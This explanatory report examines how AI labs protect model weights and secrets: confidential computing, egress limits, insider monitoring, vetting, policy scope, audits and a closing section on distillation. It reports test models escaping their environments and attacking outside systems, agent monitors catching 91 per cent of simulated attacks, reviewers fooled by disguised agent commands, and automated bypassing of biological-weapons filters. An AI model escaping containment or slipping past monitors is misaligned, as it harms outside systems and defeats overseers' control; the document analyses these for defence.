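A lab can encrypt its stored weights so that a stolen disk is useless. But to run the model, an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights into memory, where an administrator with enough privileges can read them. That administrator might work for the lab or for the cloud company that owns the machine.

Confidential computing is a way to protect the weights at that point, and RAND recommended it in its 2024 report on weights. It relies on processors that keep a region of memory closed to everything outside it, including the operating system and the people who administer it. It works roughly as follows:

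1. The lab encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. The processor that is to run the model produces a signed measurement of the software in its protected region.
3. The key server compares the measurement with the version that the lab has approved, and it releases the key only if they match.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside the protected region and runs the model there.

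An administrator who tries to copy the memory then gets only encrypted data, and one who alters the software doesn't get the key. The main remaining risks are that the processor has a flaw or that somebody gets the lab to approve bad software. The lab no longer has to trust everyone who runs the machines, but it has to trust the people who review the code, so the review rules matter more.

Anthropic has tightened its protection of weights since 2025. In an essay on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had set up computer clusters with strict access controls and begun to require them for training and running its most sensitive frontier models, according to VietTimes' *Cựu kỹ sư OpenAI cáo buộc Anthropic*. He said it also planned to move research into similarly secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. In a post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet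 With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve "its security and alignment". He didn't say how much of the delay was for security.

### How long it takes to send a trillion weights

Egress controls limit what data can leave a network, where it can go, and how fast. OpenAI refuses internet connections by default, which limits where data can go. Anthropic has also limited how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights, and considers this its most unusual control. The speed limit relies on the weights file being large.

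A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief would need 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours, to send it over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

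At a gigabit per second, a thief can copy the whole model in under two and a half hours. At a megabit per second, the transfer takes three months, during which the thief has to avoid notice and the lab may release something better. These times double if the lab stores each weight in two bytes, and halve if the thief can first compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality.

The limit slows theft, which gives the lab time to detect and stop it. If software detects a 93-day transfer on the second day, the lab can block it when the thief has about two per cent of the file. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected to reach rates so low that an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would still struggle to get the weights out before somebody noticed. Setting the limits had already forced the company to work out where its data was going.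 It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks.

The cap has to apply to the total data leaving the environment. If it applied to each connection, a thief who opened ten connections at one megabit per second each could copy out a terabyte in 9.3 days instead of 93. The computers that run a model for customers also have to send answers out all day. If together they produce a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, that is 32 megabits per second, or a terabyte in less than three days. A busy lab therefore can't put everything under a cap of one megabit per second. It has to send answers by a separate route, check that only answers pass along it, and keep the tight cap for everything else.

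Staff also sometimes have good reasons to move weights quickly, for example to a new data centre. Each transfer like this needs an exception to the cap, and a well-informed thief would wait for one. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do in 2025.

### Why the limit is useless for an idea

A secret training method might fit in a sentence of 200 characters, which is 1,600 bits at one byte per character. A connection of one megabit per second would carry it in less than two thousandths of a second. Even if the lab slowed the connection to one bit per second, too slow for any work, the sentence would get out in about 27 minutes.

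A researcher can remember a secret that fits in a sentence and repeat it over dinner, without using a network connection. Most of the other controls on files also fail to stop this kind of theft. Two-person authorisation doesn't apply because the thief doesn't have to open the weights, and the thief doesn't have to install a program or read a processor's memory either. The recorder that OpenAI found behind a television could store a conversation on its own memory card without using the company's network.

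Source code is much closer in size to a sentence than to a model's weights. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, is two megabytes and takes 16 seconds to send at one megabit per second. Limits on transfer speed therefore won't stop someone from stealing it, but strict limits on where data can go may, and so may restricting access to the repository. Anthropic's plan to move research into more secure clusters should therefore help protect code and records of experiments, though it can do little to protect what a researcher has understood.

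For a secret that small, the lab has to limit who hears it, through tenting, and then trust the people who do. Albeu reports that Colin Reed, a former American intelligence analyst, compares the problem to that of Venice, which in 1291 isolated its glassmakers on the island of Murano because it understood that people with a strategic skill were targets. AI labs can't isolate their researchers, who go home in the evening and often move to other companies.

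Labs can make their staff harder for spies to find and approach. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy filters on their screens on public transport, according to Mint. It often repeats these instructions on Slack. These precautions cost little and hinder a spy's first step, working out who is worth talking to.

### Logs, alarms and former spies

Logging means recording who opened what, when and from which device. It makes theft harder to hide and easier to investigate, though it doesn't directly block anything. Anomaly detection software searches these records for behaviour that is unusual for the person or their job. If an engineer who normally opens 20 documents a day opens 600 on a Sunday, the software raises an alert.

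Anthropic says it collects its security logs in one place, analyses them automatically and monitors its network for intruders. It also uses honeypots, which are decoys such as a folder that appears to hold something valuable. Nobody needs to open a decoy for their work, so anyone who does looks suspicious. In 2025, about 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles.

Software that monitors staff for signs of theft produces many false alarms. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its software wrongly flags one per cent of the innocent each month. It will flag about 50 innocent people a month and, if it works, the thief. Somebody has to investigate all of them, and the innocent may resent it. If the lab makes the software less sensitive, it will annoy fewer people but be more likely to miss a patient thief.

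In August 2026 OpenAI said that AI systems triaged almost all initial security alerts before they reached a human analyst, and that people remained responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Its models also search for employees and programs with more access than they need. This helps with tenting, because people who change teams can easily keep permissions from their old projects. In August OpenAI also reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that on 3 November OpenAI announced another round of work, in which researchers from Cathedral Systems, the start-up that says it hacked Anthropic, would test its defences. It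 also raised its top reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000.

Labs have been hiring people from intelligence agencies, partly because software is better at detecting unusual downloads than suspicious new friendships. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks hiring, describes counter-intelligence recruitment as a new phenomenon at frontier AI firms, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a Reuters report from November 2026. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and about $500,000. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer who works for the consultancy Control Risks, said companies want such people for their ability to spot employees stealing secrets and outsiders using blackmail or coercion. She teaches executives that a seemingly chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop may have been planned.

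Former intelligence and law enforcement officials do quite different jobs at the labs. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Other appointees can offer contacts and advice, but they are further from daily security and unlikely to be the ones who notice an engineer copying files. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on OpenAI's board. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, belong to an advisory council at Anthropic.

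Security staff may also have little power over their bosses, who tend to have the widest access. "Security teams don't have a veto," said Kathy Lavinder, who recruits for security jobs. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, told Reuters that, by his own estimate, about 90 per cent of companies completely ignored the risk of a spy getting to an executive. Tenting and two-person authorisation would be weaker if senior people could exempt themselves.

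### Vetting and researchers from abroad

Labs vet applicants to avoid hiring someone who would steal from them. They verify applicants' identities and work histories and check for undisclosed ties to a rival or a government. Google and OpenAI had begun screening staff and applicants more closely by June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which relays another Financial Times report. Some investors, including the venture capital firm Sequoia, were encouraging companies they had funded to do the same.

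Identity checks directly address the applicants with false identities whom Anthropic described to investors, but they are much less use against an honest recruit who changes later. Anthropic also warns in its stock-market filing that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security start-up Above Security, told the Wall Street Journal that companies usually verify a person's identity and then trust what the person does, which misses threats that develop over time. He has a commercial interest in this view because he sells software for watching employees, but the known cases fit his description. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the first alleged upload, and Alfozan came to OpenAI after five years at Meta.

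The harder dispute is over nationality. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States were from China and 37 per cent were American. Several officials in the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese nationals at technology companies a national security weakness. The reasoning is that a government has more leverage over someone whose family lives under its control, whatever that person wants to do.

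Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in a podcast that he was 90 per cent sure both companies already had Chinese spies. He wants mandatory background checks and possibly aerospace-style limits on hiring foreigners, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the spying claim irresponsible. Coxon knows how the two labs hire, and it would be surprising if no intelligence service had tried to place somebody there. But he gave a probability without identifying a case, and such a claim puts every Chinese colleague under suspicion.

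Will DePue started a related argument by saying that Anthropic did not like to hire Chinese people and that OpenAI employed many more. VietTimes reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment and was still hiring people who trained in mainland China, including several graduates of one Wuhan university this year. Xiang Ligang, who founded a Chinese technology news site, said that DePue was giving a personal opinion, not Anthropic's policy, and that a company that turned away talent for political reasons would weaken itself. Yao Shunyu, who worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and gave the company's "anti-China" statements as one of his reasons.

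A ban on Chinese nationals would probably be bad for security as well as unfair. It would exclude more than a third of the leading researchers in the United States, though presumably almost none of them have stolen anything. Some would take jobs in China and bring what they had learned in America with them. The ban would also miss thieves of other nationalities, including Americans who need money.

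Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues instead for a clear, published system based on risk, with the closest checks on foreign employees in sensitive roles, such as those who handle weights, source code or unreleased models. This is far better than a ban because most foreign staff could keep working, but it still treats a foreign engineer with access to the weights differently from an American with the same access. A lab could avoid much of that unfairness by giving everyone with such access the same thorough checks, and repeating them, since the recorded cases developed after hiring. This would cost more and wouldn't satisfy people who think nationality itself is the risk. The government could help with the checks, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists personnel vetting among the kinds of assistance agencies may offer AI companies.

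Labs can't decide staff access entirely for themselves, because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for all users and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after negotiations. That decision covered only those two models, so the government could impose a similar restriction on a later model from Anthropic or any other lab.

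## How well do the internal controls work?

Public evidence is limited, and most of it comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic, which publishes the most, doesn't claim that its controls would stop its most trusted employees or a determined state. Laws now require labs to describe their security, but none sets a minimum standard. Hardly anyone outside the companies can check whether the controls work as described.

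### Whom Anthropic's policy leaves out

Anthropic sets out its security promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ greatly on security.

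Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which date from 2025. It recommends much stronger protections for the industry once AI can do the work of a top research team. These are security roughly at RAND's SL4 and controls that would hold against malicious insiders with the widest access, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations by itself. Its own plans for that stage include research into extreme security, AI analysis of its internal records, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews.

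Anthropic's 2025 standard put sophisticated insiders out of scope, and that exclusion probably still stands. Anthropic repeated it in its February 2026 Risk Report, and also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and state programmes that specifically target the company. The July policy keeps Level 3 as the company's plan and doesn't bring any of these attackers back into scope. In its October 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic still aims for strong protection against "most attackers" and says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness in future.

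Anthropic has given two different reasons for leaving these insiders out. Until May 2025 it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion eight days before it put Level 3 into force, arguing that the dangers Level 3 addressed didn't warrant the extra protection. It worried mainly that many people would get help with weapons from an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's refusals than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. In February 2026 it wrote instead that stopping such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

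The 2025 argument is reasonable if the danger is widespread misuse but much weaker if it is espionage, because a foreign intelligence service needs only one employee to steal one copy of the weights.

"Sophisticated" is also misleading, because Anthropic defines it by a person's access to systems that process weights, not by their skill. An engineer with no talent for deception would count. It is unclear whether the definition includes technicians at the cloud companies whose machines run the models. If it does, the standard leaves out many people who have never worked for Anthropic.

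Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk, according to Constantin. Calling a threat out of scope means only that Anthropic doesn't claim those measures are enough to stop it.

Anthropic mostly checks its own controls. Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked. Outside experts have to review a risk report only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out a lot.

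Employees are another check, but Anthropic recently limited their access to its risk report. It used to promise the full report to all staff with regular clearance. Since July it has promised the full version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest, because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. As with tenting, this means fewer people can notice errors in the report.

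### What other labs and the law require

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are also voluntary. Governments have added three sets of rules. The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful models, and companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

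| Rule | Outside attackers | Insiders | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Most attackers without state backing | Only those without access to systems that process weights | Mainly its own executives, board and Trust |
| OpenAI's framework | Names no strongest attacker | Calls for limits on access, but doesn't define which insiders these should stop | An internal group advises and executives decide; the framework also calls for outside security audits |
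| Google DeepMind's framework | RAND's SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research | None at SL2, included from SL3 | Google's own governance bodies |
| EU code of practice | The company must name the attackers it aims to stop | The company must include them, for example through background checks | The European Commission's AI Office; the code also calls for independent security reviews |
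| California's SB 53 | Sets no level; the company must publish how it protects unreleased weights | Covers transfers by "internal or external parties" | The state attorney general; no compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | State officials; no compulsory audit |

The two state laws mainly enforce a lab's own promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including violations of its own published framework. The law may encourage labs to promise less, because a lab that falls slightly short of an ambitious promise could be fined. It also makes it riskier for a company to publish a promise it doesn't intend to keep.

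Reporting duties are also narrow. SB 53 requires labs to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's weights and nobody was hurt, the lab might not have to tell California. This is another reason why the absence of weight thefts from the public record is weak evidence that none have happened.

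All these rules focus on weights and give little or no protection to algorithmic secrets. Their drafters wanted to prevent catastrophes rather than protect a company's lead, and a thief with the weights could use a dangerous model straight away. Anthropic's February Risk Report, for instance, discusses weight theft as one of several ways somebody might get a model without safeguards. A lab could meet every requirement in the table and still lose its training methods if an employee described them to a rival in conversation.

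### Audits and tests that few people see

Anthropic says it has tried to align its security broadly with standards such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an accountancy firm checks whether a company's chosen controls worked properly over a period of months. ISO 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation identifies and manages security risks. Audits like these are good at finding carelessness, such as a former employee's account that still works. But neither standard requires anyone to try to steal the weights, so passing is weak evidence that a spy would fail. Companies usually share the full SOC 2 report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

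A red-team exercise comes closer to showing how well the controls work, because the company pays people to attack it. Anthropic's policy history page (2026) lists plans from October 2024 to have outside specialists simulate insider threats, to sweep its offices for surveillance devices, and to plant decoy files that look like model weights. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs appear to have published how often simulated insiders succeeded.

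Anthropic has published test results for its biological-weapons filters, but no comparable results for its defenses against theft. In October 2026 it announced that it had built an automated system to find ways around the filters, and had compared it with the outsiders it pays to do the same. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of filter, the system matched the best human submission once and beat it in the other 23 comparisons. It took a day or two, while people had taken weeks or months. Readers can dispute what this proves, but they know who attacked the filters, how many trials there were and how the attacks scored.

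Labs have a good reason to be secretive, since a report on how a red team got in would help the next attacker. But a lab could publish the results of a test without the methods. For example, it could announce that 3 of 10 simulated insiders had smuggled out a dummy file, and that its security team had taken an average of eight days to notice. Investors, regulators and other labs would then learn whether the controls worked and, if the lab repeated the test a year later, whether they had improved, while a thief would learn very little.

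For now, outsiders mostly see Anthropic's own assessments of its progress. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of past targets, includes a project to build a small prototype of how its work would run on isolated networks with extreme security. Anthropic moved the first deadline from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to free people for a wider hardening effort, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it declared the goal "broadly achieved", although the team had mainly tested how much isolation would reduce productivity and had not focused on the physical security controls in the original goal. "Broadly achieved" is a generous assessment, but Anthropic disclosed the shortfall itself and says it will soon run some models for users in isolated environments.

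Anthropic's remaining security targets are uncomfortably late. The company thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and it would want the whole industry at roughly SL4 by then. It aims to be monitoring all its critical development work, including the behaviour of insiders, by January 2027, but its target for the wider hardening is July. If the capability arrives on the early date, Anthropic will be handling its most valuable model yet with about half a year of security work left.

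### Controls that failed in use

A control can also be switched off without anybody noticing. Anthropic's filters, which are supposed to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons, did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, according to the security blog rud.is in its reading of the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

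Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published in the middle of those eleven months, presented the filters as a main protection. Anthropic presumably believed that they were. Nobody stole anything in this case, and the filters have nothing to do with staff access to weights. But the case shows that when a lab describes a control, outsiders learn what it designed, not necessarily what is running.

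The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the August report a moderately positive update, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and wouldn't have expected the company to reveal them all. His judgement depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, which is plausible, but no outsider can confirm it.

According to Frenkel and colleagues, models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing in 2026 escaped their test environments and attacked outside computer systems. Labs rely on network restrictions to limit what leaves these environments, so the incidents are good evidence that the restrictions were weaker than the labs believed. They are only indirect evidence about the security of the networks that hold model weights.

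Uninvited researchers have provided some of the best tests of the outer defences. Besides the break-ins by Hacktron and Cathedral Systems, independent researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that they had found bugs at OpenAI that let them read employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' chats. The researchers said that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports, while OpenAI said it had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. Nobody seems to dispute that the flaws existed. Several groups got in within a few months, which makes it hard to believe that a well-funded intelligence service could not. As far as is known, none of these groups reached model weights.

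### What OpenAI's staff say

In November 2026 Reuters reported that employees had been warning OpenAI about its security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter described the complaints, according to the version in The Indian Express. Staff had complained to top executives and the board, arguing that foreign governments could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. When OpenAI announced that it had found a recorder in an executive conference room, some former employees said they were not surprised.

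Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, and those changes were not always checked for security flaws.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company was among the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in its security programme. She said its recent actions "show that program doing its job". The company said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has a strong approach under Dane Stuckey, who became its chief information security officer in October 2024.

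Unnamed sources deserve some caution, because people who feel that their bosses ignored them are more likely to call a reporter than people who think security was fine. Some of the complaints also concern the years before Stuckey arrived. But independent evidence supports parts of their account. New York Times reporters saw emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of model tests, and those employees say that no new security measures followed. Hacktron's researchers also reached the shared code repository that staff had complained about. OpenAI replied by describing its spending and current practices, but didn't address the claim that managers failed to act for years.

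The recorder is mixed evidence for Widmann's defence. OpenAI's security team found it, but prosecutors say the engineer had already been recording for weeks.

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved engineers to security. One of Reuters' sources said the decision at OpenAI came from Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development. Anthropic moved product engineers, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response to that summer's incidents. The moves took engineers away from other work, so they are decent evidence that managers had come to think the existing protection was inadequate. They aren't evidence that it is now adequate. Product engineers can tidy up permissions and separate systems, but most have no training in spotting a spy. Cathedral Systems announced its break-in at Anthropic about two months after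 the reassignments, when much of the work had probably barely begun.

Most of the testimony concerns OpenAI, which might reflect worse security or just more former employees willing to talk. It is therefore a reason to doubt OpenAI's past security but not a sound basis for ranking the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who has criticised the company's approach to safety and now leads a research non-profit, told Frenkel and colleagues that the 2026 incidents were "in some sense" specific to OpenAI but that other companies were not much better.

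### Fifty innocent people for four or five thieves

False alarms would outnumber real ones even at a lab with several thieves. Suppose that 5 of a lab's 5,000 employees are stealing from it, and that its software catches 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The software would flag about 50 innocent employees and four or five thieves.

- It flags 4 or 5 of the thieves (90 per cent of 5 is 4.5).
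- It flags about 50 innocent people (1 per cent of 4,995).

About eleven in twelve of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If the lab repeats the exercise every month and the false alarms are random, it will flag about 570 innocent employees at least once in a year.

A second, independent check raises the share of suspects who are thieves. Suppose investigators look into everyone on the list and still suspect nine in ten of the thieves and one in ten of the innocent people. That leaves a manageable list of about 4 thieves and 5 innocent people. But the two checks together have missed nearly one thief in five, and investigators have examined the private conduct of 50 innocent colleagues.

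American nuclear weapons laboratories faced this problem when they screened employees with lie detectors. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would fail too. If they set it to fail far fewer people, about 40 would fail, including only 2 of the spies. Software that monitors computer use may well be more accurate than a polygraph, but its users face the same choice between accusing many innocent people and missing most of the guilty.

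Nobody has published a detection rate for staff monitoring at an AI lab, so the 90 per cent above is only an assumption. A lab can't easily measure the rate from real cases because it doesn't know how many thieves it missed. Researchers in other fields use simulated cases instead. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator et al., 2013) studied about 5,500 users at a company after a separate team had inserted records of fake misconduct. The detection system scored each user's activity for each day. At best, it ranked a malicious day above an innocent one about 98 per cent of the time, and its 50 most suspicious entries contained 65 times as many malicious days as a random 50 would. But if only one entry in 5,000 were malicious, a list of 50 with 65 times the usual share of malicious entries would still contain, on average, less than one.

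Anthropic has published some figures on its own alarms, but they cover software that monitors its AI coding agents rather than its staff. As of February 2026, one model reviewed a sample of the agents' actions and raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest, plus about 20 full transcripts. In tests, the first model caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated subtle attacks and did better on some smaller sets. Anthropic had not tested the second model. If it discarded half the real attacks that the first model flagged, the system would catch only about 46 per cent. To know whether its controls would catch a thief, a lab has to test all the stages together, including the human review.

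The same report supports the worry that people approve requests out of habit under two-person authorisation. Anthropic found that when employees reviewed commands its agents proposed, even simple attempts to make a command look relevant could get past them. It thought this was probably because these reviews almost never turn up anything malicious. Approvers may take more care over requests to open a file of model weights, which are rarer and more serious, but they too will almost never see an attempted theft.

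Restricting access makes theft harder and detection easier. If only 200 people can reach the weights and all 5 thieves are among them, the same alarm flags 4 or 5 thieves and only 2 innocent people. Anthropic would call those 200 people sophisticated insiders, a group its standard leaves out even though monitoring would work best on them. Restricting and monitoring access is less useful for protecting algorithmic secrets, which more people know and can take without using a computer.

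### Speed against security

Many of the critics think the labs know what to do but that competition stops them from doing it. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security firm Abundant Security, told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Saxe has a commercial interest in saying this, but DePue, a former OpenAI employee, makes much the same claim about AI leaders in general.

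The argument is roughly that security slows research down, and a lab that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investment to rivals that don't. The lab also doesn't suffer all the harm from a theft. If a state uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients. So each lab adopts less security than would be best for everyone, and none can fix this alone. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. It says it rewrote its policy partly because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful developer paused while others carried on.

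The weak point is that a lab can also lose its lead through theft. Suppose a lab is 26 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, and a control would delay its work by 2 weeks. A lab that cares only about its lead should adopt the control if it cuts the chance of losing the whole lead to a thief from 30 per cent to 15 per cent, because that saves 3.9 weeks on average. It should refuse if the control cuts the chance from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, because that saves only about half a week.

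The decision therefore depends on a probability that the lab can't measure, because it doesn't see the thefts it misses. Managers with a release date to meet will find it easy to believe the low figure. This seems to explain the OpenAI testimony better than indifference to security does. It also fits the executives' answer to the two employees who wanted closer monitoring of model tests. Even where the low figure is right, the control might still be worth having to protect people outside the lab.

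Events in 2026 count against the stronger claim that labs can't give up speed at all. OpenAI says it has slowed some of its AI development, and it moved engineers off other work. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly for security. Both companies acted after embarrassing public incidents, and OpenAI was by then facing questions from the White House. If Reuters' sources are right, a few months of outside pressure changed more at OpenAI than years of warnings from its own staff. Selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026 and OpenAI planned to do, may encourage or discourage new security measures. Such measures could put investors off by delaying products, but a well-publicised theft could also put them off.

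Anthropic has tried to address this problem with two promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risks are contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it promises to match them, again by delaying if necessary. This is sensible because a lab loses much less by being careful when its rivals are careful too. But the second promise depends on strong evidence about other companies' defences, and labs publish hardly any. An auditor who ran the same simulated thefts at every frontier lab could provide that evidence. Without such an auditor, each lab has to guess how careful its rivals are, and a lab in a hurry has a strong incentive to underestimate them.

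## How does querying one model help to train another?

Training a language model mostly means showing it text and adjusting its weights so that it predicts that text better. The text can come from books and websites or, in distillation, from another model.

Engineers developed distillation to shrink models they already owned. They had full access to the teacher, so they could train the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. An outsider usually gets only the answers and has to collect more of them to compensate.

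### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses them to pick a token. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small models to reproduce the probabilities of larger ones. Their models recognised handwritten digits and speech, but the method works the same way for words.

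A formula called the softmax turns scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of word $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Models normally run at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature "softens" the probabilities, bringing them closer together.

Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "She poured the tea into the" and has only three words to choose from.

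| Word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| mug | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| bathtub | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

A student trained on this sentence from a book would learn only that the next word was "cup". The teacher's probabilities also show that "mug" would have been nearly as good and "bathtub" would have been odd. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good model has a small chance of mistaking for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of mistaking for a carrot. At a temperature of 1, these differences between wrong answers are often too small to affect training, so the student's developer raises the temperature for both models.

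Training then reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from its targets:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,H(p, q) + (1-\alpha)\,H(y, q')$$

In the first term, $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities. In the second, $y$ is the correct word and $q'$ is the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1. The cross-entropy, $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the target. The weight $\alpha$ is usually close to 1, because Hinton and colleagues got their best results when the correct answers counted for much less than the teacher's probabilities.

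An untrained student gives each of the three words a probability of one third. Training on the correct word alone pushes the score of "cup" up by 0.67 and the scores of "mug" and "bathtub" down by 0.33 each (all multiplied by the engineer's chosen step size). Training on the teacher's softened probabilities pushes "cup" up by 0.66, "mug" down by only 0.18, and "bathtub" down by 0.49. From a single sentence, the student has started to learn that tea goes into mugs more often than bathtubs. The factor $T^2$ keeps these pushes about as strong as those from the correct word, and without it they would be a quarter of the size.

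A small network trained in the ordinary way to recognise handwritten digits made 146 errors in a test, and a larger network made 67. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the small network to match the larger one's softened probabilities, it made 74 errors. They then repeated this training without any images of a 3. After they corrected a setting that made the small network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the threes in the test. It had learned which shapes resemble a 3 from the larger network's probabilities for images of other digits.

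### Training on text alone

Someone who distils another company's model can rarely use this method. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) explains that developers of proprietary models often don't release the probabilities. Different families of models also divide text into different tokens, so one model's probabilities may not correspond to another's. Most distillation of reasoning therefore uses text that the teacher wrote.

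An outsider who asks the teacher just once to finish the tea sentence will probably get "cup", which is all the book provided. If the outsider asks a hundred times, the teacher will answer "cup" about 87 times, "mug" about a dozen times and "bathtub" once or twice, which gives a fair estimate of the probabilities. Nobody can do this for whole answers, because a page of text has far too many possible wordings, so the usual approach is to collect one or a few answers to each of a great many questions.

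The student's maker then discards the bad answers. In mathematics they can keep only the replies whose final answer matches a known solution, and in programming they can run the code. They fine-tune the student on what remains, meaning that they continue the training of an existing model on this smaller collection. *HEAL* (2026) gives the loss for this kind of training:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln \pi(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_{<t})$$

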